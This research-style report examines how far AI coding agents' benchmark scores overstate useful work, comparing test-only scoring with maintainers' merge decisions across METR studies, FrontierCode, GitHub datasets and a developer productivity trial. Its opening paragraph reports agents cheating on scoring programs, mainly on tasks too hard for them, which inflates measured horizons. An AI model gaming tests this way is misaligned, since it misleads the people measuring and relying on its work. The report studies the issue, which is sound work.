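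The 24-fold difference shows how far a benchmark could overstate the horizon of a model like this one if it relied on its scoring program alone. METR's published horizons don't include this error because its usual method removes the cheating it finds. Undetected cheating would still inflate them, probably most on the longest tasks. But if agents cheat mainly on tasks that are too hard for them, better models will cheat mainly on longer tasks, and the discount could stay roughly constant. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so developers may be able to reduce cheating.

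### Compilers, browsers and rewrites

Agents have now built software that would take people months or years, far longer than the tasks in either review study. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The project took two weeks, cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler can compile the core of the Linux operating system and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

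Carlini judged the code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write. Near the end, new features and repairs often broke things that had worked, and Carlini tried to fix several of the remaining limitations but didn't fully succeed. A growing gap would look like this, with excellent test results on a program that gets steadily harder to change. However, Carlini had assigned separate agents to remove duplicate code and criticize the design, so the quality might have been worse without them. Chris Lattner, a compiler expert who reviewed the code, was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026).

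Cursor had hundreds of agents write a web browser of more than a million lines in about a week. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that new agents could still understand the code and make progress, although the system needed periodic fresh starts to stop agents from drifting. Cursor also had agents move its own code editor from one interface framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The change passed the automatic checks, but Lin writes that it "still needs careful review". Cursor did merge another long-running agent's work, a rewrite that made video rendering 25 times faster.

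The clearest case of a maintainer accepting a huge change is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, estimated that moving its 535,496 lines would take a small team a full year, as quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Agents using an early version of Claude Fable did it in 11 days. Sumner merged the result, and Willison found signs that it was running on millions of devices by July 2026.

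If acceptance halved every eight hours on all kinds of work, a year-long project would have almost no chance of being merged, so the Bun rewrite rules this out as a general law. It is weaker evidence about what agents can do alone, because Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading their output and changing their instructions when something went wrong (quoted in Willison). The rewrite also had unusual advantages. Bun's tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version against the old version's behaviour, and the old code had already settled most of the design.

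Bun also shows how the standard of review can change with size. A maintainer can read every line of a 17-line fix but not of a million new lines, so Sumner had to rely much more on tests and on agents that criticized one another's work. The conditional merge rate could rise for very large changes, because maintainers can no longer look for the faults they would reject in a small one. A merge horizon measured on such projects would partly reflect less thorough review.

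Agents do so well on projects of this kind, according to a Redwood Research author, because they can write tests, run them and keep repairing the program until the tests pass. They can therefore usually recover from early mistakes in the program's behaviour. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, the author estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer than on METR's suite, after having expected a factor of four. In two very large projects, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, but the code quality was low.

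This kind of repair lengthens the half-life T but leaves the half-life L unchanged, because the agent gets a clear signal when it breaks a function but none when it chooses a design that will be awkward to extend. This difference is the best reason to expect the gap to grow on very long projects. It may not last, since Redwood Research reports that newer ways of organizing the agents would probably have made most of the code acceptable, though still not great.

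MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, shows how far test-only results can go beyond the available evidence from review. Agents must rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code, and hidden tests check whether the outputs match. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, which Epoch AI believes would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. It led the benchmark with 56%, though every model failed the most complex programs, according to The Decoder. Because the tests only compare outputs, these scores don't show whether the code is maintainable.

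These projects are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to publish a compiler that works than one they abandoned. The amount of human help also varied between projects. They can show what is possible at a given task length, but not how often agents achieve it.

### What data would decide it?

Reviews of longer tasks would be the most useful new data. On the illustrative curve, maintainers would accept 86% of passing changes on 30-minute tasks and 45% on eight-hour tasks. About 20 passing changes at each length would usually be enough to detect a difference that large, whereas comparing 30-minute tasks with two-hour tasks would take 220 at each length. Differences between projects and reviewers would raise the number needed, but a study smaller than METR's could still show whether acceptance falls steeply with length.

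Such a study would need human changes of each length as well as agent ones, and the same maintainers would have to review them all without knowing who wrote them. If maintainers accepted 70% of short human changes and 40% of long ones, a similar fall for agents would reflect how people review long changes. To distinguish a constant discount from a growing gap, researchers would have to repeat the study with a much stronger model and check whether L had grown as fast as the test horizon.

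Researchers could use Zhao's method to find out why acceptance falls on longer tasks. They could choose a long job whose first stage also makes sense as a separate task, have agents do that stage both on its own and as part of the whole job, and ask maintainers to review the code for that stage in each case. If the code is worse when it is part of the longer job, length itself is lowering its quality. If it is equally good, the extra rejections come from later mistakes or from maintainers having more code to object to.

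Reviewers could also record how long each rejected change would take to repair. If repairs to 40-hour tasks took about a third of the original time, as METR estimated for the passing changes in August, agents would still save most of the work, even if maintainers merged none of it unchanged. If repairs took close to the full 40 hours, the faults would be in the design, and someone would still have to do nearly all the work even though the tests had passed.

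## Is the gap narrowing or widening as models improve?

Between mid-2024 and September 2025, test scores rose faster than merge rates, so the gap widened in percentage points. But the share of passing patches that maintainers accepted stayed about the same. Nobody has repeated the maintainers' review with newer models, and other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Scores on a benchmark built around maintainers' merge conditions rose quickly, while developers on GitHub merged about the same share of Claude's pull requests after each upgrade as before it.

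Measuring whether the gap changes as models improve means comparing different models on the same tasks. Whether the gap grows with task length is a separate question, which researchers would study by comparing one model's results on short and long tasks.

### How much faster did test scores rise?

In its March 2026 study, METR fitted one straight line to the five models' test scores by release date and another to their merge rates. The table shows how much faster test scores rose than merge rates, in points per year. A negative number means merge rates rose faster.

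| Comparison | Difference (points a year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted for the golden baseline | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Leading models only, adjusted | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only, adjusted | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The main estimate of 9.6 has a 95% interval from about −1 to 20, so the difference could be chance, and METR calls it only suggestive. The unadjusted estimate is larger because the adjustment divides every merge rate by 0.68, which makes the rise in merge rates look almost 50% larger. The standard errors don't account for the possibility that five other models would have produced a different trend.

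GPT-5 has a large effect on the result. The "leading models" row excludes only GPT-5, and the difference falls from 9.6 points a year to 4.1. The average gap also falls, from 24.2 points to 20.6, which implies that GPT-5's gap was about 39 points. GPT-5 is the second-newest of the five models, so its weak code quality lowers the recent end of the merge line.

The trend also differs between projects by more than chance can easily explain. The gap between test scores and merge rates widened in Sphinx and pytest but seems to have narrowed somewhat in scikit-learn. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so two people's standards account for much of the overall trend.

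The merge rates are better evidence than time horizons because they don't depend on the shape of a fitted curve. Time horizons seem to show a wider divergence. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the test horizon doubled 3.6 times and the merge horizon doubled twice. But merge horizons this short are extrapolations, and the 95% interval for the difference in doubling time, −2 to 158 months, is too wide to be useful.

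### A wider gap can still be a constant discount

Suppose maintainers always merge half of the code that passes the tests. If a model passes on 40% of tasks, maintainers merge its work on 20%, and the gap is 20 points. If a later model passes on 75%, they merge 37.5%, and the gap is 37.5 points. The gap has almost doubled, although the passing code is no worse than before.

METR's data fit this pattern. Together, the adjusted and unadjusted differences imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and unadjusted merge rates by about 12.5. If maintainers had accepted passing patches from every model at the average rate of 39%, the gap would have widened by 17 points a year. METR measured 15.5, so the acceptance rate may have risen slightly. The standard error is 4.6 points, so a moderate rise or fall is also possible, but the widening gap is not evidence that newer models' passing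 code was less acceptable.

Test scores can rise very quickly on a new benchmark. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If maintainers would have merged 58% of the passing solutions throughout, the gap would have grown from 10 points to 34 with no change in the quality of passing solutions. When test scores approach 100%, as they now do on SWE-bench Verified, they have little room left to rise, so almost any improvement in merge rates narrows the gap.

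A steady acceptance rate on the same tasks doesn't prove that the discount is constant. If acceptance falls with task length, the merge horizon can grow as fast as the test horizon only if acceptance on any given task rises as models improve.

In the earlier illustration, doubling the halving length from 8 hours to 16 raises acceptance from 45% to 64% on eight-hour tasks, but only from 86% to 88% on 30-minute tasks. METR's tasks were mostly too short to show whether the halving length was increasing.

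### Did merge rates stop rising in 2025?

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a much stronger conclusion from METR's chart. It argued that merge rates had not improved since early 2025, and that language models had therefore not become better at programming for over a year.

The post compared three ways of predicting the merge rates: a steady rise, a single jump around the end of 2024 with flat stretches on either side, and no change. It tested each with leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one model, fits the line to the other four and checks how well that line predicts the missing merge rate. It then averaged the squared errors across all five models to get a Brier score, where lower is better. The last column of the table is the square root of that score.

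| Prediction | Brier score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |
| One jump | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| Steady rise | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |

The flat line's typical error was only 1.4 points lower than the steady rise's, on five data points. The release dates also put the sloping line at a disadvantage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, and the other four models came out between February and September 2025. When the test removes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it fits a slope to four models released within about seven months of each other and extends it back another eight months. Small differences between those four can then produce a large error, a problem the flat line doesn't have.

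The sloping line's error suggests that individual models scatter around the trend by about 7 points. With that much scatter, a flat line would have the lower error on average even if merge rates were really rising by up to 14 points a year. METR's figures imply a rise of 12.5 points a year before adjustment and about 18 after it, so this test could easily miss an improvement of that size.

A completely flat line also conflicts with METR's finding that merge rates rose substantially from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The version with one jump is more plausible, but the flat stretch after the jump covers only seven months, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rest of the "year" without improvement has no data. Entropic Thoughts acknowledges that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for later models, but points out that people also reported steady improvement during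 2025, when the merge rates didn't clearly show it.

Merge rates also don't reflect improvements in rejected patches. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, for example, the reasons for rejection shifted from failed tests, which METR ranks as the most serious kind of failure, to poor code quality, which it ranks as the least serious. Opus 4's patches would probably take less work to finish by hand, even though maintainers would merge about as many of them as of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

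Another reader replied to *Are LLMs not getting better?* that the five models mix product tiers, since three are from Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet line and only one is from the more expensive Opus line. This objection is fairly weak, because METR classed all four Claude models as state of the art when they came out. The same reader noted that the chart leaves out Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers considered a clear step up. That is a better objection, because a jump in late 2025 would be consistent with all of METR's data.

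Another reader thought models improve in occasional jumps, perhaps once a year, while the scaffolds around them improve steadily. METR tested all five models with the same scaffold, so its merge rates would not reflect most of the improvement in scaffolds.

### Quality scores in 2026

Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark, which scores code against maintainers' conditions for merging it, gives some idea of what happened next. On its 100 hardest tasks, the best score rose from 34.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, released in late May 2026, to 54.6% for Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September.

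Cognition revised the benchmark between the two results, so they aren't strictly comparable. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version gives zero to runs that used the internet unfairly, such as by looking up a page that contains the solution. This rule would tend to lower scores, so it can't explain the rise.

Latent.Space's *[AINews] FrontierCode* (2026) reports a huge acceleration going into December 2025 on one of the FrontierCode benchmark's three sets of tasks. If this is right, the quality of agents' code began to improve quickly just after the release of the newest model METR studied, and the flat stretch in 2025 was a poor guide to 2026. But the newsletter's author helped make the benchmark and so has an interest in the result, and FrontierCode scores don't come from human reviewers.

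Rising quality scores don't by themselves show that the gap is narrowing, because test scores also rose in 2026. On Senior SWE-Bench, Claude Opus 5's score fell to 56% of its test-only score once quality counted. This is consistent with a constant discount, although the tasks and judges differed from METR's.

FrontierCode 2.0, the newest version, suggests that the discount may be smaller for the strongest models. It has stricter merge conditions and larger tasks than earlier versions.

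| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |

The six models are within 8 points of each other on version 1.1 but span 22 points on version 2.0. The top two lose about a fifth of their score, and the others lose roughly half. If the same pattern held as models improved, a stricter standard would matter less for each new generation.

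But Cognition changed the tasks as well as the standard. The reference solutions in version 2.0 change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, so the top two may be better at large tasks. Some developers may also have tuned their models to do well on version 1.1.

### Do developers merge more code from better models?

GitHub has the largest collection of human decisions about code from 2026 models. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used a temporary loss of access to one model to study them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, but three days later a US export control directive cut off every customer's access until July 1. Most Fable 5 users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro.

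Hua followed 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. This controls for changes that affected everyone on the same day. With Fable 5 available, the share of pull requests that developers merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

This estimate understates the effect of using the model, because only 27% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5 after access returned. For a pull request that did use it, Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

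Hua also looked at five ordinary upgrades to newer Claude models, covering 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests. The newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, but the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). The share of pull requests that failed an automatic check hardly changed either.

These results provide little evidence about what an independent maintainer would accept, although at face value they suggest that the gap between test scores and useful work is widening. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the Fable 5 analysis, 95% were merged by the person who opened them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mostly shows that the person who asked for the code was satisfied with it. One reader who replied to the Entropic Thoughts post described working this way, merging everything on a one-person project and fixing problems later.

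The merge rate also had little room to rise, since developers were already merging 94.5% of their pull requests before the upgrades. Halving the remaining 5.5% would have raised the rate by almost 3 points, which Hua's interval rules out. But a better model wouldn't stop developers from abandoning pull requests for reasons unrelated to the code, such as a change of plan. Among developers who had left at least one pull request unmerged, the estimate is too imprecise to help much. Their merge rate changed by 1.3 points less than that of similar developers who didn't upgrade, with an interval from −6.9 to +4.3.

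Hua thinks the main reason for the flat merge rate is that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. After an upgrade, they didn't write longer descriptions, mention more files or ask for new features more often, so they probably weren't giving the new model harder work. If most tasks were easy, the merge rate could stay almost unchanged even if the new model wrote much better code on difficult ones.

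## What do merge rates on public repositories tell us?

Published merge rates for coding agents on GitHub range from under 40% to over 90%, depending on the agent, the projects and which pull requests a study counts. Developers keep a lot of agent code, but these rates are a poor basis for correcting benchmark scores. They leave out attempts that developers discarded in private, and they count as failures some pull requests that went unmerged for reasons unrelated to the code. They also lack data on how long the tasks take humans, so nobody can convert them into a merge horizon.

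### How researchers find agents' pull requests

Coding agents usually leave a trace in the pull requests they open. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduces AIDev, a public dataset of these requests built by searching GitHub for traces of five tools. OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor put their names at the start of the branch name (a branch is the working copy of the code that contains the change). Devin opens requests from its own account, and Claude Code adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude".

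The searches miss agent code that developers submit without such a trace. Willison warned in October 2025 that a tracker of agents' pull requests greatly undercounted Claude Code. AIDev may undercount it too, since only 459 of the 33,596 pull requests in its most detailed subset come from Claude Code. Unmarked AI code can also end up in the human comparison group, which makes agents and people look more alike than they are.

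A pull request can be merged, closed without merging, or still open. Some studies divide the merged requests by all requests, while others leave out the open ones. This choice alone can change the merge rate by more than ten percentage points.

### Merge rates in AIDev

The first version of AIDev, from July 2025, contained 456,535 pull requests from 61,453 repositories. Li and colleagues calculated merge rates for 7,122 of these pull requests, from projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity), and compared them with rates for 6,618 pull requests by people in the same projects. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) expanded the dataset to 932,791 pull requests, with detailed records for 33,596 from projects with more than 100 stars.

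Several teams analysed the detailed records in 2026, some for the mining challenge at MSR, a conference on software repositories. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) calculated merge rates for all 33,596 pull requests. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) excluded requests that were still open. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) also required a permissive software licence and a review or comment from someone other than the creator, which left 7,156 requests.

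| Author | All requests, 500+ stars | All requests, 100+ stars | Open requests left out, 100+ stars | Reviewed by someone else, 100+ stars | Median time to merge, 500+ stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 82.6% | 85.8% | 77.9% | 18 minutes |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 65.2% | 74.6% | 74.5% | 2.4 hours |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 59.0% | 71.3% | 71.9% | 6.9 hours |
| Devin | 48.9% | 53.8% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 2.2 hours |
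| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 43.0% | 55.0% | 68.0% | 17.2 hours |
| People | 76.8% | – | – | – | 3.9 hours |

Codex's merge rate is 40 points higher than Copilot's across all requests, but only 10 points higher among requests that someone else reviewed. Much of the difference probably comes from when the requests are opened. Codex users can revise or abandon its work in private and open a request only when they are satisfied. Copilot opens a draft as soon as someone assigns it a task, so its abandoned attempts are public.

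In projects with at least 500 stars, Li and colleagues' figures imply merge rates of 75% for Codex and 83% for people, excluding open requests. Nakashima and colleagues give a human merge rate of 82.6%, below Codex's 85.8%, but the human requests come only from projects with at least 500 stars, where merge rates are lower.

Ehsani and colleagues found an overall merge rate of 71.5%, but 65% of the pull requests came from Codex. The other four agents together had a merge rate of 51%. Across all agents, developers merged 84% of documentation changes, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. In the earlier, smaller sample, developers merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes and 76.5% of people's.

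Li and colleagues contrast their merge rates with scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, and conclude that agents do much worse in real projects than on benchmarks. This comparison exaggerates the problem because it lacks a human baseline. Codex's merge rate of 65.3% is 85% of the human rate, though Copilot's 38.2% is only half of it. The tasks also differ from the benchmark's, so even merge rates measured relative to humans don't isolate the effect of a stricter scorer.

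### The same developers with and without Claude Code

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li et al., 2025) compares 567 Claude Code pull requests with 567 that the same developers made in the same projects without the tool. The Claude Code requests came from 157 projects and were opened between February and April 2025.

| | Claude Code | Same developers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
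| Merged without later changes, as a share of merged requests | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Merged without later changes, as a share of all requests | 46.0% | 53.3% |
| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |

In Watanabe and colleagues' study, Claude Code's merge rate was 92% of the human rate, while in METR's controlled review, maintainers accepted test-passing patches at only 58% of the human rate. The difference in Watanabe and colleagues' study may be even smaller, because the researchers went back as far as April 2024 to find enough human pull requests. Among the 238 human pull requests from the same months as Claude Code's, the merge rate was 87.0%, and the remaining difference of three points could easily be due to chance.

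However, developers chose which work to give to Claude Code. Its merged requests were more likely than human ones to include tests (19% versus 5%) and refactoring (25% versus 15%), which reorganizes code without changing what it does. The developers also adopted the tool within weeks of its release, so they may have been unusually keen to make it work.

"Without later changes" only means that nobody added a commit (a recorded set of edits) after the first one. A developer could have rewritten half of Claude Code's work before making that first commit. Of the 214 merged requests that changed later, 48% needed bug fixes, 29% documentation and 23% style corrections. Claude Code helped with the revisions in 41% of these requests.

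### Does size affect the merge rate?

Larger changes are somewhat less likely to be merged. Ehsani and colleagues found a Cliff's delta of 0.17, which means that if every unmerged pull request is paired with every merged one, the unmerged request is larger in about 58% of pairs. Failed automatic checks were more strongly related to whether a request was merged, and each additional failed check lowered the odds of merging by about 15%.

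Microsoft published a more complete record in March 2026, covering all 878 pull requests that Copilot's coding agent opened over ten months in dotnet/runtime, the core of its .NET software platform. Of the 788 that were no longer open, developers had merged 67.9%, compared with 87.1% of those from Microsoft staff and 79.7% of those from outside contributors. The agent's merge rate fell from 80% for changes of up to 10 lines to 64% for those of 101 to 500 lines, then rose to 72% for those above 1,000 lines. Microsoft thinks the largest changes did better because they were mostly mechanical and carefully defined.

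As in METR's review studies, though, line counts are a poor guide to how long a task takes. In one of Microsoft's pull requests, the agent found a subtle bug in unfamiliar code and fixed it with a single line, plus tests. The developer who assigned it estimated that finding the bug by hand would have taken hours, perhaps a day. Another request removed obsolete settings from 112 files and changed 2,720 lines, but the developer could have done it in a couple of hours. The figures for size therefore can't show whether maintainers accept less of agents' work as tasks take longer.

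Preparation seems to have mattered more than size. At first, the agent couldn't download the packages it needed to build the software and had no instructions for the project. The merge rate was 38% before Microsoft began fixing these problems and 69% afterwards. The first figure comes from only a few weeks of requests, and developers were also learning which tasks to assign. Still, a low merge rate can result from a bad setup as much as from a weak model.

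Merge rates also vary a lot between collections of projects. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, counted 9,428 agent requests in 489 Python projects up to November 2025. Developers merged 90% of Codex's requests but only 38% of Devin's, compared with 54% of Devin's in AIDev. Each agent's rate stayed fairly stable while a project was using it.

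### Why developers close requests without merging

Most rejected pull requests give little evidence that the agent's code was bad. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 353 rejected requests from AIDev by hand. They found a clear failure by the agent, such as a failed test, in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as being a duplicate or a trial run, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

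Ehsani and colleagues found a similar mix in their sample of 600 pull requests. They classified 228 as abandoned without meaningful human review and 142 as duplicates, while 99 failed automatic checks, 34 had incorrect or incomplete code, and 38 were no longer accessible. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 326 bug fixes and found that the most common reason they went unmerged was that another pull request had already solved the problem (22%).

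Duplicates are a particular problem for agents because asking an agent to try again takes little effort. If a developer asks for three versions of a change and merges the best one, the merge rate is 33%, even though the developer got what they wanted and may have found all three acceptable.

Developers close some pull requests because the idea behind them was wrong. Microsoft's developers asked the agent to make .NET reject a certain pattern in text searches. It made the change cleanly, but the tests it had to alter showed that the existing behaviour was intentional. The developer who closed the request estimated that the agent had saved several hours of investigation, but the request still counts as a failure in the merge rate.

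Merged requests can also contain human work. Peralta and colleagues examined 364 merged requests and found that reviewers had given feedback or added their own edits in 15.4% of them. The share was 59% for Copilot and under 1% for Codex, which is consistent with Codex users doing more of the revision before opening a request.

These judgments can change the result substantially. Developers had merged 63% of the 9,799 requests that Peralta and colleagues sampled from. Counting merges that needed a reviewer's help as failures lowers the rate to about 53%. Excluding every rejection without a clear failure by the agent instead raises it to about 83%.

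Policies against AI contributions seem to explain few rejections in these samples. Ehsani and colleagues found four requests with licence or ownership problems, such as an agent that couldn't sign a required legal agreement. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), project policies generally allow AI assistance if contributors disclose it and a person takes responsibility. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues point out in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) that projects that ban AI requests altogether are missing from AIDev. The published rates therefore describe only projects willing to consider such code.

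### Does merged agent code last?

If reviewers were accepting bad code, developers should later have to undo or repair it unusually often. There is little sign of this so far. Microsoft's developers reverted 3 of the 535 merged pull requests from agents (0.6%) and 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%). Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people and found that the agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's, or less often.

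*Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged requests. Developers did not modify agent code sooner than human code in the same projects, although the result depended on the agent, the date and the method of comparison. Earlier reports by GitClear, a company that analyses code changes, had suggested that developers revise AI-assisted code more often. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows how much the methods of such studies differ, with observation periods from three days to at least five months.

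Code can also survive because nobody uses it or wants to change it. All these studies start with merged code, so they can't measure how many attempts developers rejected first.

### One agent with merge rates of 80% and 40%

Suppose a developer gives an agent 100 tasks that would each take a person two hours. The developer reviews the results, discards 50 and opens pull requests for the rest. Reviewers merge 40. The public merge rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%, but the agent produced mergeable work on only 40 of its 100 tasks. If the developer had used a tool that opens a pull request for every task, the public merge rate for the same work would have been 40%.

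Suppose also that the developer had to correct 10 of the 40 merged changes before submitting them, so the agent did 30 tasks alone. The table converts each rate into a 50% horizon, assuming that b, the steepness of the success curve, is 0.8.

| What counts | Merge rate | 50% merge horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Merged changes, out of 50 submitted | 80% | 11 hours 19 minutes |
| Merged changes, out of 100 attempts | 40% | 1 hour 12 minutes |
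| Merged changes without human edits, out of 100 attempts | 30% | 42 minutes |

The first two horizons differ ninefold, more than the sevenfold reduction METR found when it replaced test scoring with maintainer review. The last row is closest to a benchmark score, because on benchmarks every attempt counts and nobody can repair the result.

Even 30% would overstate the agent's success rate if the developer had picked tasks that looked easy. If the 100 tasks came from a backlog of 200, and the agent could have done only 10 of the other 100 alone, its success rate on the whole backlog would be 20%. Microsoft acknowledges this kind of selection in its own data, where developers gave the agent more limited tasks and kept more of the work that needed judgment.

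As in Hua's sample of Claude users, developers often merge changes they asked for themselves. Yoshioka and colleagues found that submitters had themselves merged 77.5% of merged agent requests, compared with 57.6% of human ones. The share of agent requests merged by the person who wanted them is probably higher, because Devin submits from its own account, so a developer who assigns it a task and merges the result doesn't count as the submitter. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, which reports a 91.5% merge rate for Claude Code, warns that a high merge rate with a low review rate doesn't mean that another person approved the code.

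### What would a usable calibration need?

To correct a benchmark using real merge decisions, researchers would need a log of every attempt, including those that developers abandoned before opening a pull request. The log should record why each attempt ended and what people changed. Ideally, researchers would draw the tasks at random from a project's backlog before anyone judges whether an agent could do them.

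Each task would also need a human completion time, measured or at least estimated before the agent starts. Otherwise a merge rate of 60% could describe ten-minute fixes or week-long projects. As in METR's March 2026 study, independent maintainers should review the agent's changes alongside human ones without knowing which are which. The human changes should be of similar type and length.

| Source | Every attempt | Human time per task | Independent reviewers | Matched human changes |
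|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDev | No | No | For some requests | Same projects |
| Watanabe and colleagues | No | No | Not required | Same projects and developers |
| Microsoft | Nearly | No | Not required | Same project, different tasks |

Researchers would also have to run hidden tests, like those in a benchmark, on every attempt. GitHub's merge rates mix changes that would pass such tests with changes that would fail them, so they don't give the merge rate conditional on passing. With the test results, researchers could use the log to estimate both a test horizon and a merge horizon for the same tasks.

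If results were independent, about 200 test-passing changes would be enough to estimate the merge rate among such changes to within 7 percentage points. Microsoft's team assigned the agent almost that many tasks in February 2026 alone, so a large project could collect enough attempts within months. Timing people on the same tasks and having independent maintainers review every change would be much more expensive.

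## Why did experienced developers gain less than the benchmarks suggested?

In early 2025, when the best models had 50% time horizons of about an hour, METR ran a randomized trial that measured people's working time, including the time spent fixing an agent's code, which GitHub merge rates don't capture. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI. Lenient scoring explains part of the contrast with benchmark results, but not why AI slowed the work. Explaining the slowdown also means accounting for the time developers spent prompting, waiting and checking, and for their mistaken belief that AI was helping. Later evidence suggests that AI now speeds developers up, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

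### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large and mature, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task.

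The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They submitted their changes to the project's normal review, made the revisions reviewers asked for, and reported their total working time. The measured time therefore includes the work of meeting the project's standards, which test-only scoring leaves out.

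| | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest (forecast and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6), so their error was mostly in judging AI's effect on their speed.

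Since the developers were free not to use AI, access to it shouldn't have slowed down anyone who knew when it helped. The slowdown means they overestimated its benefits, accepted slower work because it was less tiring, or used AI more than usual because they were in a study. Becker and colleagues think overestimation probably contributed. The evidence for the other two explanations is mixed. Some developers said the experiment had led them to overuse AI, but AI slowed them about as much as it slowed the others.

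### How much of the gap can scoring explain?

The 18 issues in METR's study came from two of the trial's projects and had taken the developers 78 minutes on average. An agent with a one-hour horizon would be expected to pass the tests on about 44% of tasks that long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed on 38%, so METR concluded that getting the code to work was no harder here than on its benchmark. But every change that METR reviewed needed repairs, and METR's estimates imply that these would take about 26 minutes for a change that had passed the tests and 48 minutes for one that had failed.

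These estimates show roughly how much a stricter scorer matters. The table gives the developer's expected time on a 78-minute issue, assuming that prompting the agent and reading its code take no time.

| What counts as finished | Developer repairs the rest | Developer redoes the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes the tests | 30 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Code that is mergeable | 40 minutes | 78 minutes |
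| Time implied by the trial (19% more than 78) | 93 minutes | 93 minutes |

If developers repair the agent's work, the stricter standard adds 10 minutes, about a sixth of the 63-minute gap between the benchmark-based prediction and the trial. If they discard any work that isn't mergeable, it adds 30 minutes, two-thirds of a 45-minute gap. The second figure is close to an upper limit, because it treats every rejected draft as worthless. Even then, the developer would only be back at the 78 minutes the work takes without AI, so at least 15 minutes of the gap must come from something else.

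The calculation is rough, partly because it applies the trial's average slowdown to issues from only two projects.

### Prompting, waiting and reviewing

Screen recordings show where some of the extra time went. The researchers labelled 84 hours of usable recordings, covering 74 tasks. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on the screen.

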